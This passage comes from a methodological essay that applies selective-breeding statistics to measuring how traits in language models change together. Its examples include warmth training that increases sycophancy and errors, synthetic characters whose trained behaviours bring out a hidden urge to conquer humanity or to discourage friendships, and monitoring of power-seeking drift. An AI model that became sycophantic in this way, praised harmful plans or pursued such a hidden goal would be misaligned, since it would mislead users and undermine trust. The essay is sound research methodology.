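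In a fruit-fly experiment on alcohol, drift could have been mistaken for coupling. Morozova, Anholt and Mackay (2007), in *Phenotypic and transcriptional response to selection for alcohol sensitivity in Drosophila melanogaster*, bred two resistant lines, two sensitive lines and two control lines. They had reason to suspect a link with smell, because alcohol exposure reduces the activity of some genes that flies use to detect odours. One sensitive line did respond less to a repellent smell, and if it had been the only sensitive line, the link would have looked real. But the other sensitive line showed no such loss, and the difference between the selection groups was far from significant (p = 0.70).

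Drift also shows up directly in the flies' genes. In the same experiment, the "Fast" version of a gene for breaking down alcohol had a frequency of 79 per cent in one control line and 24 per cent in the other. Only chance and any natural selection in the laboratory had acted on either line.

*Basal metabolic rate of aged mice is affected by random genetic drift* (2008) reports a similar result in mice bred for wheel running. After 16 generations, selection had no detectable effect on the resting metabolism of old mice, but replicate lines within the same selection group differed strongly. The experiment began in 1993, according to *Large changes in detected selection signatures after a selection limit in mice*, and has four selected lines and four controls. A researcher who compared only one selected line with one control could have concluded that breeding for running raises metabolism, lowers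 it or has no effect, depending on the lines they picked.

### What a single pair can still show

Many laboratories have inherited only one high line and one low line. They can still test whether a difference between the two is too large to be explained by drift, because population genetics predicts how far two lines should diverge by chance.

The calculation uses the inbreeding coefficient F, which starts at 0 and rises towards 1 as a line loses genetic variation. If one version of a gene has frequency p and raises the trait by an amount a per copy, the gene contributes 2ap to the line's average, because each animal carries two copies. Across many lines, drift gives p a variance of Fp(1 − p), which gives the line averages a variance of 4a²Fp(1 − p). The gene contributes 2a²p(1 − p) to V, the inherited variance in the founding population. The variance across lines is therefore 2FV, and the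 difference between two independent lines has a variance of 4FV.

*Combined detection and introgression of QTL in outbred populations* applies this result to two lines that differ by one genetic standard deviation. The variance within each line is (1 − F)V. Setting 4FV equal to (1 − F)V gives F = 0.2, so two lines with that much inbreeding should typically differ by about one genetic standard deviation without any selection.

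The drift difference has a standard deviation of 2√(Fh²), in units of the standard deviation across individuals. Falconer's breeding scheme should produce an F of 0.27 after 20 generations. For a trait with a heritability (h²) of 0.4, the drift difference then has a standard deviation of 0.66, so 95 per cent of unlinked pairs would fall within about ±1.3 standard deviations across individuals. About one pair in eight would differ by more than one of these units, and hardly any by more than two. Error in measuring the averages widens the range.

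*A new mouse model of ADHD for medication development* applies this kind of test to one hyperactive line and its control. The researchers used the lines' inbreeding, published heritabilities and the number of families measured to calculate a 95 per cent interval for differences due to drift. They treated differences outside the interval as likely effects of selection.

The test depends heavily on the heritability. If the published value is 0.2 but the true value in these mice is 0.4, the calculated limit in the example will be 0.9 standard deviations instead of 1.3, and drift will exceed it too often. The test also needs a large direct response. When both traits are equally heritable, theory predicts that the difference in Y, in standard deviations, will be r times the difference in X. If selection has separated the lines by five standard deviations in X, Y has to differ by about a quarter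 as much to exceed the limit. If the separation is only two, Y has to differ by nearly two-thirds as much, and the test will miss most real links.

As with correlations, a laboratory that compares its two lines on many traits needs a stricter limit.

### Comparing lines instead of animals

With replicate lines, the experimenter can measure drift instead of predicting it. The analysis has to treat lines as *nested* within treatments, meaning each line belongs to only one treatment. It compares the differences between treatments with the differences between lines within the same treatment.

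Morozova and colleagues measured the direct response to selection on alcohol sensitivity by timing how long flies could stay upright in a column of alcohol vapour. At generation 25, the line averages were 2.9 and 2.7 minutes for the sensitive lines, 7.4 and 8.8 for the controls, and 17.6 and 19.3 for the resistant lines. The variance between treatments, scaled to represent single lines, is 126.7, and the variance between lines within treatments is 0.8. Their ratio, the F statistic (unrelated to inbreeding), is about 155, which gives p = 0.001, so selection clearly changed the trait.

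To see what can go wrong, suppose an experimenter scores climbing as the correlated trait in 50 flies from each of six lines. Within a line, individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points.

| Treatment | First line | Second line | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 58 | 50 | 54 |
| Control | 49 | 53 | 51 |
| Low | 51 | 45 | 48 |

The averages rise from low to high, and the variance between treatments, on the same scale as before, is 18. If the experimenter ignores the lines and uses the variation among individual flies for comparison, the expected variance of an average of 50 flies is 10²/50, or 2. The ratio is 18/2 = 9, and p is 0.0002. In this analysis, selection for aggression appears to have improved climbing.

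But the two high lines differ by 8 points and the two low lines by 6, even though the lines in each pair had the same treatment. The variance between lines within treatments is 19.3. The ratio is therefore 18/19.3 = 0.93 (p = 0.48), so the treatments differ no more than lines would differ through drift alone.

Treating flies from the same line as independent is pseudoreplication, the same error as treating answers from the same model as independent. If lines vary this much by drift and selection has no effect on climbing, a test that makes this error will give a significant result about 73 per cent of the time. Measuring 500 flies per line instead of 50 raises that to 97 per cent.

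The correct test is hard to pass when there are few lines. With two lines in each of three treatments, the variance between treatments must be at least 9.6 times the variance between lines to reach the 5 per cent level. With four lines in each, 4.3 times is enough. In the experiment of Edwards and colleagues, female aggression, measured after two hours without food, passed easily (a ratio of 52.8, p = 0.005). Seven other traits, including starvation resistance, mating speed and lifespan, did not pass, and Edwards and colleagues concluded that the response seemed specific to aggression.

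The data don't fully support that conclusion. For one measure of movement, the ratio was 5.5 (p = 0.10), but the same ratio from four lines per treatment would have given p = 0.03. Edwards and colleagues calculated that 28 generations of selection should change the time flies take to mate by about 40 minutes multiplied by the genetic correlation, and that they could not have detected a correlation below 0.3. The results are good evidence against a very strong link between aggression and mating speed, but they don't rule out a moderate one.

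Experiments with only selected and control lines face a similar limit. *Artificial selection for nonreproductive host killing in a native parasitoid*, a study of wasps, used three lines of each kind, reasoning that drift is unlikely to move all the selected lines the same way. There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six lines are selected, so the chance that drift alone puts all three selected lines above all three controls is 1 in 20. That is the relevant chance if the experimenter predicted the direction, but it rises to 1 in 10 if a result in either direction counts. Experimenters know the direction of a direct response beforehand, but often don't know the direction of a correlated one.

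### A consistent response from neighbouring genes

A correlated response that appears in every replicate is not drift, but it may come from hitchhiking rather than a shared cause. Two genes that lie close together on a chromosome tend to be inherited together. If the founding population happens to carry a growth gene next to a colour gene, breeding for growth will change colour too. Every replicate from that population starts with the same pairing, so adding replicates will not reveal the hitchhiking.

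*Coat colour in mouse populations selected for weight gain* reports that two coat-colour genes changed in frequency by more than drift could explain. But the association between these changes and the difference in weight gain weakened over the generations, as expected if reshuffling of the chromosomes was gradually separating the colour genes from neighbouring genes that affect growth. If the colour genes had affected growth themselves, reshuffling would not have weakened the association.

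Falconer tried to prevent this problem by breeding the founding strain without selection for about 15 generations, so that neighbouring genes had time to separate. Experimenters who cannot do this can check whether the association fades. Neighbouring genes differ in practice from a shared cause because a breeder could keep the growth gene and lose the unwanted colour.

### The realized genetic correlation

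Selecting on X and measuring Y is half of an experiment. The other half selects on Y in separate lines and measures X. Crabbe, Phillips and colleagues (1990), in *Estimation of Genetic Correlation*, discuss this two-way comparison for mice and rats bred for their reactions to drugs. Together, the two halves give the *realized genetic correlation*:

r² = (correlated response of X / direct response of X) × (correlated response of Y / direct response of Y)

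The formula follows from the two equations at the start of this section. With equal selection intensities, the ratio for Y is r × h(X)/h(Y), and the ratio for X is r × h(Y)/h(X). Multiplying them cancels the heritabilities, the units, and the selection intensities, even if the intensities differ.

Suppose breeders select one set of mice for weight and another for tail length, with these invented results:

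| Selection for | Change in weight | Change in tail length |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 6 g | 4 mm |
| Tail length | 3 g | 10 mm |

The ratios are 3/6 = 0.5 for weight and 4/10 = 0.4 for tail length. Their product is 0.2, so the realized genetic correlation is √0.2, or about 0.45. It is positive because both correlated responses went in the same direction as the selection. If both had gone the opposite way, the experimenter would take the negative root.

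The ratios can differ without one trait having more influence over the other. With equal selection intensities, the theory predicts ratios of 0.4 and 0.5 for a correlation of 0.45 if weight is 0.8 times as heritable as tail length. With heritabilities of 0.6 and 0.1, a correlation of 0.3 would produce ratios of 0.73 and 0.12, which could easily be mistaken for a one-way effect.

Breeders run these experiments because the correlation across individual animals is a poor substitute for the genetic correlation. Crabbe and colleagues point out that the two can even have opposite signs. The environment may cause this difference. For example, a good diet could make individual mice both heavier and more fertile, even if the genes that increase weight reduce fertility.

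The fly experiments on aggression and alcohol come close to the two-way design because both started from the same base population. The lines that Edwards and colleagues bred for aggression did not differ significantly in alcohol tolerance (p = 0.58), and the lines that Morozova and colleagues bred for alcohol tolerance did not differ significantly in aggression (p = 0.19). Together, the two results make a strong link less plausible than either does alone, but with two lines per treatment they do not show that the correlation is zero.

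A correlation of zero would not show that the traits have separate genes, either. Carey (1988) observes that two traits can share all their genes and still have a low genetic correlation. This happens when some genes raise both traits while others raise one and lower the other, so their effects cancel.

### When the two directions disagree

The standard theory predicts that whichever trait the breeder selects, the correlated response in the first generation will be the same, once scaled by the standard deviations and the intensity of selection. In longer experiments, the responses often differ. Falconer, in *Selection of mice for growth on high and low planes of nutrition* (1960), treated growth on a rich diet and growth on a poor diet as two traits and selected for each in separate lines. Two estimates of the realized genetic correlation were 0.67 and 0.65 over the first four generations,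 but 1.25 and −0.02 over generations 5 to 13.

A true correlation cannot exceed 1, so the assumptions, the estimates or both were wrong. Bohren, Hill and Robertson (1966), in *Some observations on asymmetrical correlated responses to selection*, showed by algebra and computer simulation that selection itself can cause the disagreement, even in a population too large to drift. In their model, four genes affect two traits. One affects only trait 1, another affects only trait 2, and a third raises both. The fourth has a version that raises trait 1 and lowers trait 2 by the same amount, and this gene causes most of the disagreement.

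Let every gene start at a frequency of 0.5, except that the opposing version starts at 0.2. Selection for trait 1 eventually takes it from 0.2 to 1, and selection for trait 2 takes it from 0.2 to 0. The gene that raises both traits goes from 0.5 to 1 either way. The correlated responses then add up as follows, in units of the full effect of replacing one version of a gene with the other:

| | Effect on trait 2 of selecting for trait 1 | Effect on trait 1 of selecting for trait 2 |
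|---|---|---|
| Gene that raises both | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Opposing gene | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| Total | −0.3 | +0.3 |

After nine simulated generations, selecting for trait 1 had lowered trait 2 by 0.39 standard deviations, while selecting for trait 2 had raised trait 1 by 0.38. The direct responses to selection were 2.28 standard deviations for trait 1 and 1.55 for trait 2. Dividing each trait's correlated response by its direct response gives 0.17 for trait 1 and −0.25 for trait 2. The product of these ratios is supposed to estimate the square of the correlation between the traits, but here it is negative, so it can't yield a valid correlation.

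Selecting a trait upward and selecting it downward can affect a second trait differently, for a similar reason. Bohren and colleagues discuss a fruit-fly experiment in which selection for more bristles on the abdomen also increased the bristles on the side of the thorax, but selection for fewer had no correlated effect. A rare gene version that raises both counts would explain this. If its frequency starts at 10%, it can rise by 90 percentage points but fall by only 10. Reporting only the difference between the high and low lines would hide the asymmetry, so it is better to compare each line with the controls.

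Bohren and colleagues conclude that symmetry is perhaps more surprising than asymmetry. Their model shows that selection can produce large disagreements, but not that it produced any particular one. Falconer's 1960 experiment had only one line for each combination of diet and direction, so drift may have contributed to the gap between 1.25 and −0.02. The six 1973 replicates show how much single lines can vary.

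### Causes that run one way

The two-way breeding experiment usually cannot show which trait causes the other. Suppose a larger body gives a mouse a stronger grip, but a stronger grip does not affect its size. Selecting for size will strengthen grip. Selecting for grip will also increase size, because many of the mice with the strongest grip are large. Both ratios are therefore positive, and the realized correlation does not indicate which trait is the cause.

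The simulations of Bohren and colleagues also show the opposite error, in which two genes affect both traits but the result looks like a one-way effect of trait 2 on trait 1. Neither trait affects the other. One gene raises both traits, the other raises trait 1 and lowers trait 2, and both start at a frequency of 0.2. Selection for trait 1 adds 0.8 to trait 2 through the first gene and subtracts 0.8 through the second, so trait 2 does not change. Selection for trait 2 adds 0.8 to trait 1 and subtracts only 0.2, so trait 1 rises, by 0.77 standard deviations after nine generations.

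To learn the direction of causation, an experimenter has to change one trait without selecting for its causes, for example by using exercise to strengthen a mouse's grip without making the mouse larger. In language models, a filter keeps hedged texts regardless of what made them hedged, while training can teach hedging itself. If formality causes hedging, a filter for hedged texts will tend to keep formal ones and so raise formality as well. Training that adds hedges without changing the style around them doesn't necessarily raise formality.

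With interventions of the second kind, multiplying the ratios can hide a real effect. Suppose each extra point of formality adds half a point of hedging, but hedging has no effect on formality. Training that raises formality by 10 points raises hedging by 5, while training that directly raises hedging by 10 points leaves formality unchanged. The ratio for hedging is 5/10 = 0.5, the ratio for formality is 0/10 = 0, and their product is zero, as it would be for two unlinked traits. A developer who relied on the product would expect to make the model less formal without affecting its hedging, but hedging would fall by half a point for every point of formality removed. Both ratios therefore belong in the results, each with an interval calculated from replicate lines or chains.

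## Training one trait in a language model and checking the other

An experiment that trains one trait in a language model and checks another needs runs that raise the first trait, runs that lower it, and controls, as in a breeding experiment with high and low lines. It also needs runs that train an unrelated trait, because training on almost any new material can change a model in ways that have nothing to do with the trait being taught.

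### Four kinds of training run

To test whether formality affects hedging, the experimenter writes four sets of answers to the same prompts. One set is formal, one is informal, one is full of nautical metaphors, and one consists of the starting model's own unedited answers. All four contain the same hedges. Each set trains several fresh copies of the starting model, with new random seeds for every copy. These invented averages, in percentage points, show why the nautical runs matter:

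| Training text | Change in formality | Change in hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | +20 | +9 |
| Informal | −12 | +1 |
| Nautical metaphors | 0 | +4 |
| Unedited answers | 0 | +1 |

Compared with the unedited runs, formal training raised hedging by 8 points, informal training didn't change it, and nautical training raised it by 3 points without changing formality. The nautical result suggests that learning any new style makes this model hedge more, which would hide a drop in hedging from informal training. Compared with the nautical runs, formal training raised formality by 20 points and hedging by 5, while informal training lowered formality by 12 points and hedging by 3, so hedging changed by 0.25 points per point of formality in both directions.

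This comparison is fair only if the unrelated training changes the model about as much as the formal training does. Using the same number of examples does not guarantee that, because some styles are easier to learn than others. The experimenter should check that the models learned the nautical style as thoroughly as the formal one, and that both groups differ from the starting model by about the same amount, for instance in the probabilities they assign to a fixed set of ordinary texts. Using two or three unrelated traits is safer than using one, since nautical metaphors may have their own link with hedging.

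As with the fly lines, the unit of analysis is the training run, not the answer. In *The learner who does not learn* (2026), a study of tutoring models, the researchers trained each condition only once, so they acknowledge that they cannot tell small differences between conditions from the noise of random starting weights. Their main result, a collapse in 100 per cent of cases under every setting, does not depend on small differences, but correlated responses are rarely so clear.

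### Warmth and sycophancy

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) gives the final results of the warmth experiment described earlier. The training text came from 1,617 real conversations with a chatbot. GPT-4o rewrote the chatbot's 3,667 replies in a warmer style without changing their content. The five warm models made more errors on all four sets of test questions, with increases ranging from 4.9 points on general knowledge to 8.6 points on medicine.

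Sycophancy here means agreeing with a false belief that the user has stated, such as "I think the answer is London" in a question about the capital of France. Only about 4 points of the 11-point gap reported earlier for such questions reflect greater sycophancy, because the warm models also made about 7 points more errors when users stated no belief.

Even those 4 points may partly result from measuring the effect in percentage points rather than odds. On average, warmth training multiplied the odds of an error by about 1.5, which adds 7 points to an error rate of 20 per cent and 10 points to one of 40 per cent. The original models also made more errors on questions that included false beliefs, so a general loss of accuracy could widen the gap between the warm and original models on those questions even if sycophancy did not change. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that warmth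 causes errors than that it causes sycophancy in particular.

The errors seem to have a social component. The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when users said they were sad, and shrank to 5.2 points when they expressed admiration or deference. A general loss of ability would not obviously depend on the user's mood. Four of the five warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. The exception, Llama-8b, lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test, so general damage may explain some of its errors.

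The cold-style control, which the final version reports for three models, lowers warmth instead of changing an unrelated trait. If learning any new style added 3 points to the error rate and coldness removed 3, the cold models would look unchanged, and the experimenter would wrongly attribute the whole rise in the warm models to warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained the cold GPT-4o more gently than the warm one because the cold model's training was unstable. They used identical settings for the warm and cold versions of the open models.

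Ibrahim and colleagues trained one warm version of each model. Their main analysis covers 439,792 answers and gives very small p-values, but those answers come from only ten models, or five pairs of original and warm versions. Counting each pair as one case, all five changed in the predicted direction, which would happen by chance one time in 32. That is reasonable evidence for the direction of the effect, but its size is less certain because every warm model learned from the same rewritten conversations and nobody repeated the training.

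### Building a coupling from documents

The warmth experiment tested a link that the models already had, whereas Hahm and colleagues created new links, so they knew where each one came from. Besides Ducky, the rubber duck described earlier, they invented Acaciawl, which loves owls and acacia trees, and Quanquer, which studies quantum mechanics to conquer humanity. For each character, a language model wrote 1,000 documents, including encyclopedia entries, news articles and excerpts from novels. Hahm and colleagues mixed these with an equal amount of ordinary web text and trained two models, Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B, to predict the text.

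They then trained the models on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only one of the character's behaviours. For Acaciawl, the questions were about favourite animals and the answers named the owl. To test for the other behaviour, they asked ten questions about favourite trees, ten times each, and had a judge model count the answers that named the acacia.

Models trained only on the questions and answers, without the documents, showed the other behaviour in none of the 100 answers, so the rates of 23 to 93 per cent reported earlier required both stages. Two other judges scored the answers behind those rates and found 25 to 93 per cent, so the result does not depend on one judge.

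The rest of the experiment used only Qwen3.5-9B. In that model, training on the intended behaviour brought out the other in 49 to 93 per cent of answers. Hahm and colleagues compared this with training on similar behaviours that the documents did not mention, then reversed the direction of training, and finally added a third behaviour:

| | Acaciawl | Quanquer | Ducky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour trained | Loves owls | Prefers quantum research | Talks like a rubber duck |
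| Other behaviour | Loves acacias | Wants to conquer humanity | Discourages friendships |
| Other behaviour after similar training | Cats 0%, eagles 9% | AI 0%, chemistry 10% | Teacher 0%, Mickey Mouse 4% |
| First behaviour after training on the other | 100% | 97% | 0% |
| Third behaviour after training on the first | 100% | 71% | 64% |

### Similar training as a control

The similar behaviours serve as a strict unrelated-trait control. The models again learned from 1,000 examples with the same kinds of questions, and they gave the new answer every time. A model trained to love cats had therefore changed about as much as one trained to love owls, but it never chose the acacia. This also answers the objection that the documents had only made "acacia" a familiar reply to questions about trees.

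For Acaciawl, the selectivity may come partly from the documents. The instructions for writing them included the rule that anyone who prefers a different animal also prefers a different tree, so the model could have learned this as a fact. The instructions for Quanquer and Ducky contained no such rule, yet the effect was about as selective, so the rule is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The error bars in the experiment show only how much one trained model's answers vary across random seeds. Hahm and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so we can't tell how much a second trained model would differ. The effect appeared in all six combinations of character and model and was zero in the controls, so chance is a poor explanation for it. Its size is much less certain. For example, the difference between 0 per cent for cats and 9 per cent for eagles may have nothing to do with the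 animals.

### The reverse direction

Training on acacias brought out the owl trait, and training on conquest brought out the quantum research trait, but training Ducky's model to discourage friendships never produced the rubber-duck voice. Hahm and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the serious prose of the training answers taught the model a competing style. If they are right, the failure was caused by the training text rather than a lack of coupling, and answers that discouraged friendships in several voices might have given a different result.

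Multiplying the breeders' two ratios would be misleading here too. One ratio is at least 0.49 and the other is zero, so their product is zero and Ducky's two behaviours would look unlinked.

Each reverse result comes from a single training run, and Hahm and colleagues report no reverse runs without the documents. The missing comparison matters most for Acaciawl, because the original model denied having favourites and training on acacias taught it to name one. It might then have named an owl when asked about animals, even if it had never read about Acaciawl. Training the original model on the same acacia answers would show whether it does.

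### Couplings that pass through a third behaviour

Hahm and colleagues next added 1,000 documents that linked each character's second behaviour to a third. Ducky's described an assistant that discourages friendships and recommends whisky as a birthday present for classmates. A judge model checked the whole collection and found no document that described both the rubber-duck voice and the whisky. But after training on the rubber-duck voice alone, the model recommended whisky in 64 per cent of answers.

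An experimenter who tracks only two traits may therefore find a coupling that runs through a third. Searching the training text for places where the two occur together would not reveal this indirect link, but removing the third trait might. In a separate test, Hahm and colleagues trained the model to avoid a character's second behaviour before training it on the first. The second behaviour then stayed at zero, while the first still reached 98 to 100 per cent. If training the model to avoid the friendship behaviour in the same way also stopped the whisky recommendations, that would be good evidence that the link runs through the friendship behaviour.

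### Loss of coherence as a third factor

Training can also make two traits change together by degrading the model's output. Besides the model that wrote mostly emojis, Roe and colleagues had models that were trained to be hopeless and ended up repeating apologies or single words, or echoing the question. A row of emojis contains no hedges or formal connectives, so the scores for both traits would fall to zero even though neither trait affects the other.

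A judge's coherence score may miss milder damage. In the continual chains with preference training, coherence scores fell only a little, but the average sentence had become much shorter by the fourth generation. *Perplexity*, an automatic measure of how surprising a text is to a model, can also mislead. It falls when the text repeats itself, so broken text can look better than normal text. Roe and colleagues therefore also calculated it on short slices, where the model cannot see the earlier repetitions. Sentence length and the share of emojis are simpler checks.

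Amplifying a trait did not always ruin the text. The models that became more sycophantic stayed fluent on the surface while praising plans such as replacing surgery with essential oils. Their praise had also become formulaic, but damage is a less likely explanation for a change in hedging in these models than in the models that wrote emojis.

An experimenter can test whether damage explains a joint change in two ways. The first is to train an unrelated trait until coherence falls by the same amount. If formality and hedging change as much in those runs, the damage is enough to explain the result. The second is to save copies of the model early in training, as Ibrahim and colleagues did from halfway through the first pass over the data. If hedging has already changed while the text is still coherent, damage cannot be the reason. The experimenter should choose the stage for this comparison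 before seeing the hedging scores and use the same stage in every run.

### The risk of comparing only coherent answers

Discarding the incoherent answers and comparing the rest can create an apparent effect where none exists. Suppose the starting model gives 50 careful answers, of which 20 hedge, and 50 casual answers, of which 5 hedge, so 25 per cent hedge overall. Training on optimism then makes 10 careful and 30 casual answers incoherent, without changing whether any answer hedges. This leaves 40 coherent careful answers, of which 16 hedge, and 20 coherent casual ones, of which 2 hedge. The hedging rate now appears to be 18/60, or 30 per cent, because more casual answers were discarded and casual answers hedge less often.

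Discarding incoherent answers can also hide a real effect. If optimism makes the model write exclamations too short to contain hedges, a judge may mark them as incoherent. Comparing only answers with equal coherence scores would then hide this reduction in hedging. Adjusting statistically for coherence has the same problem, because coherence is partly a consequence of the trait.

The experimenter should therefore report the whole effect first, with every answer included, and give the adjusted figure separately. Sometimes the two figures barely differ. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, the warm models wrote shorter answers than the originals, averaging 734 characters instead of 877, and longer answers were slightly more accurate. Brevity could be a rival explanation for the errors or part of how warmth causes them, but adjusting for length reduced the effect of warmth only from 7.4 to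 7.0 points.

### Re-pairing traits in the training data

Two traits may be coupled because they often occurred together in the training text, or because the model produces both with the same internal mechanism. Similarly, two traits in an organism may be correlated because separate genes for them tend to be inherited together, or because a single gene affects both. Recombination, the reshuffling of chromosomes, gradually separates genes that are inherited together but, as Chebib and Guillaume point out in *Pleiotropy or linkage?* (2021), cannot split the effects of a single gene.

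An experimenter can reshuffle training text in the same way. In the earlier text example, this means removing the hedges from 60 of the formal texts and adding hedges to 60 informal ones:

| Texts per 1,000 | Original | Re-paired |
|---|---|---|
| Formal and hedged | 120 | 60 |
| Formal only | 180 | 240 |
| Hedged only | 80 | 140 |
| Neither | 620 | 560 |

Re-pairing the traits in the training texts keeps the totals for each trait the same, but formal texts now hedge no more often than informal ones. The experimenter trains some models on the original set and others on the re-paired set, then trains all of them to be more formal. If hedging rises less in the re-paired models than in the others, at least part of the coupling came from the pairing in the text.

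If hedging rises equally in both groups, the conclusion is less certain. The model's original training included many examples of formal, hedged prose, and a thousand re-paired texts may be too few to undo that association, just as a few generations of recombination may not separate genes that are close together. Repeating the test with larger re-paired sets would help. If the rise in hedging shrinks steadily as the sets grow, that would suggest the traits are linked by co-occurrence in the training text, whereas little change would suggest a shared mechanism. The distinction is less sharp than in genetics, because a model also learns its internal mechanisms from text.

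Hahm and colleagues looked inside the model for such a mechanism. They found the direction in its internal activity that separates answers showing a character's first behaviour from answers without it, and pushed the model along it. At the best settings, the second behaviour then appeared in 60 to 90 per cent of answers. It still appeared in 60 to 80 per cent after they removed any overlap with the second behaviour's own direction, so the coupling seems to involve more than both behaviours having the same internal direction. These figures exaggerate the usual effect because they are the best results from many settings, each tested with ten answers. But a similar search in a model that had not read the documents found nothing.

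Re-pairing could also weaken an unwanted coupling. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth and honesty often conflict in human conversations, and that training on examples of warm but honest disagreement might help. It is still unclear whether this would keep a model both warm and accurate. Their rewritten replies were meant to keep the original facts, so the link between warmth and error more likely comes from earlier training than from those replies.

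### From one generation to a chain

Even a well-replicated intervention covers only one model generation. Hahm and colleagues also raised the rates of behaviours to nearly 100 per cent, whereas drift moves a trait by a few points at a time. A change that small may have a proportionally smaller effect on the other trait, or none.

A chain can also change the coupling. Once a model mentions both owls and acacias in its answers, the next model trains on text that pairs them, which may strengthen the link. The link may also disappear if each generation starts from a fresh copy that has never read about Acaciawl and trains only on text about animals, because the preference for acacias may then have no way to pass to the next model.

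To test whether formality affects hedging within a chain, the experimenter can rewrite 20 of the 1,000 training texts in a formal style in every generation, leaving the hedges unchanged. In the control chains, they rewrite 20 texts with nautical metaphors instead. If the effects of the rewrites add up, formality will be 10 points higher than in the controls after five generations. If each point of formality adds half a point of hedging, hedging will be 5 points higher. By the earlier formula, drift gives hedging a standard deviation of about 2.8 points over five generations, so with accurate scoring, an experiment with seven chains in each group would detect the difference at least 80% of the time.

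The experimenter should also run chains without any rewriting and compare the two slopes. If formality alone links the traits, hedging should rise by half a point for each point of formality gained by drift, as it does under the push. A steeper slope in the untouched chains would suggest that something else also moves both traits, or that hedging affects formality. Pushing hedging in another set of chains would test the second explanation. Drift creates smaller differences than the push does, so comparing the slopes takes more chains. With these figures, the correlation in the untouched chains would be about 0.57, and detecting it would take about 22 of them.

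The experimenter can also stop pushing formality up after the fifth generation and run both the restarted and continual chains for five more. If formality returns to the level of the controls and hedging falls too, hedging still depends on formality. If formality returns but hedging stays high, the chain is now passing on hedging independently of formality, and making the model less formal will no longer remove it.

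## Predicting coupling from the starting model

Running chains to learn which traits move together takes a lot of training. A forecast would identify the coupled traits beforehand, using only the starting model and the planned procedure. *Reviving Your MNEME* (Kassem, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for predicting side effects, but it compares a model before and after training, so it detects changes that have already happened rather than forecasting them.

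A forecast also reduces the number of chains the later test needs. If it narrows the search from 190 pairs to five, detecting a true correlation of 0.7 takes about 19 chains instead of 30.

An experimenter may want to know how two traits will drift together, or how one will respond when training pushes the other. The answers can differ, and some methods give only one of them:

| Method | What it needs | Forecasts co-drift? | Forecasts the response to a push? |
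|---|---|---|---|
| Train one generation many times | One round of training per replicate | Yes | Yes, if the push is a filter on the text |
| Compare gradients | The model's weights | Yes | Yes |
| Compare internal directions | The model's internal activity | Yes, from many batches of text | Yes |
| Prompt for one trait | Only the ability to prompt | No | Yes |
| Read the training text | Only the text | Hardly | Yes |

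### Training one generation many times

The most direct way to forecast coupling is to run only the first generation, many times. In each replicate, the starting model writes a new set of training texts, a copy of the model trains on them, and the experimenter scores every trait of the trained copy. The average change in scores estimates the shared trend. To estimate the noise covariance C in the drift model, the experimenter computes the covariance matrix of the deviations from that average and subtracts the error covariance found by rescoring an unchanged model.

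If the traits drift freely, multiplying C by t gives the forecast for t generations. In a restarted chain, where only a fraction α of a deviation in either trait survives each generation, the forecast is

C × (1 − α²ᵗ) / (1 − α²).

When α = 0.5, three-quarters of the eventual total co-drift appears in the first generation. We can estimate α by training a second generation from some of the copies, but not from a single generation alone.

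Stopping after one generation saves training but requires more scoring, because the drift is small. In the earlier calculation, with 1,000 training texts and 250 scored answers per trait, detecting a correlation of 0.7 after one generation took 399 replicates. Scoring 4,000 answers per trait raises the reliability to 0.8 and lowers the number of replicates to 23. Those 23 replicates need less than a sixth of the training in the earlier plan of 15 chains with ten generations each, but about twice the scoring.

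The forecast also assumes that later generations behave like the first. Someone who saw only the first step of the owl experiment by Vo and colleagues would not have predicted the later decline.

Some evidence suggests that the pattern of covariances can be stable. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) trained four models on four datasets with three random seeds each, for 48 runs in all. They measured how far each model's internal activity moved along seven directions representing traits such as honesty, harmlessness, power-seeking and sycophancy. A single axis accounted for 78.6 per cent of the variation between runs. Movement along it mainly combined lower harmlessness and helpfulness with higher power-seeking. Leaving out any one dataset barely changed the axis's direction, so covariances from some training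 sets largely carried over to others.

The seven directions overlap, which would make the traits correlate even without coupling, but after correcting for this the leading axis still accounted for at least 67 per cent of the variation. A more serious problem is that the runs differed in model and dataset as well as seed. In two of the four models, fine-tuning on harmless school mathematics moved the model in almost the same direction as fine-tuning on bad medical advice, only less far. The axis may therefore partly reflect a general effect of fine-tuning rather than coupling. To forecast co-drift, one would first subtract the average for each combination of model and dataset, leaving only the differences between seeds.

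### From covariances to a response

Breeders use a covariance matrix to predict how several traits will respond to selection at once. They describe the selection with a *selection gradient* β for each trait, which measures how much an individual's relative success at reproducing rises with that trait when the other traits stay the same. LibreTexts' *The Response of Multiple Traits to Selection* gives the equations for two traits:

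R₁ = V₁β₁ + C₁₂β₂

R₂ = V₂β₂ + C₁₂β₁

R is the response, V is a trait's inherited variance, and C₁₂ is the inherited covariance. For any number of traits, the equations become R = Gβ, where G is the genetic covariance matrix from the earlier drift formula.

A trait can therefore change in the opposite direction to the selection on it. In a population of Darwin's finches, only 15 per cent of the birds measured in 1976 survived to 1977. Selection favoured heavier birds, deeper bills and, other things being equal, slightly shorter bills. Yet average bill length rose from 10.63 to 10.95 millimetres in the next generation, because bill length was genetically correlated with weight (0.95) and bill depth (0.90).

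The same can happen with text. Suppose a filter favours formal texts (β = 0.2) and mildly disfavours hedged ones (β = −0.05). In the running example, it does this:

| Kind of text | Texts per 1,000 before | Chance of being kept, relative to average | Texts per 1,000 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal and hedged | 120 | 1.10 | 132 |
| Formal only | 180 | 1.15 | 207 |
| Hedged only | 80 | 0.90 | 72 |
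| Neither | 620 | 0.95 | 589 |

Across these texts, the variances are 0.21 for formality and 0.16 for hedging, and the covariance is 0.06. The equations give

formality: 0.21 × 0.2 − 0.06 × 0.05 = 0.039

hedging: −0.16 × 0.05 + 0.06 × 0.2 = 0.004.

Formality rises by 3.9 points, and hedging rises by 0.4 points even though the filter selects against it. Hedging would hold steady if the filter's β for it were −0.075.

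This forecast assumes that the next model copies the surviving texts faithfully. If it learns only part of each difference, but the same fraction for both traits, both responses shrink and their ratio stays the same. Single-generation replicates can test this, because the variances and covariance of their changes should be in the same proportions as those of the traits in the text.

### Comparing gradients

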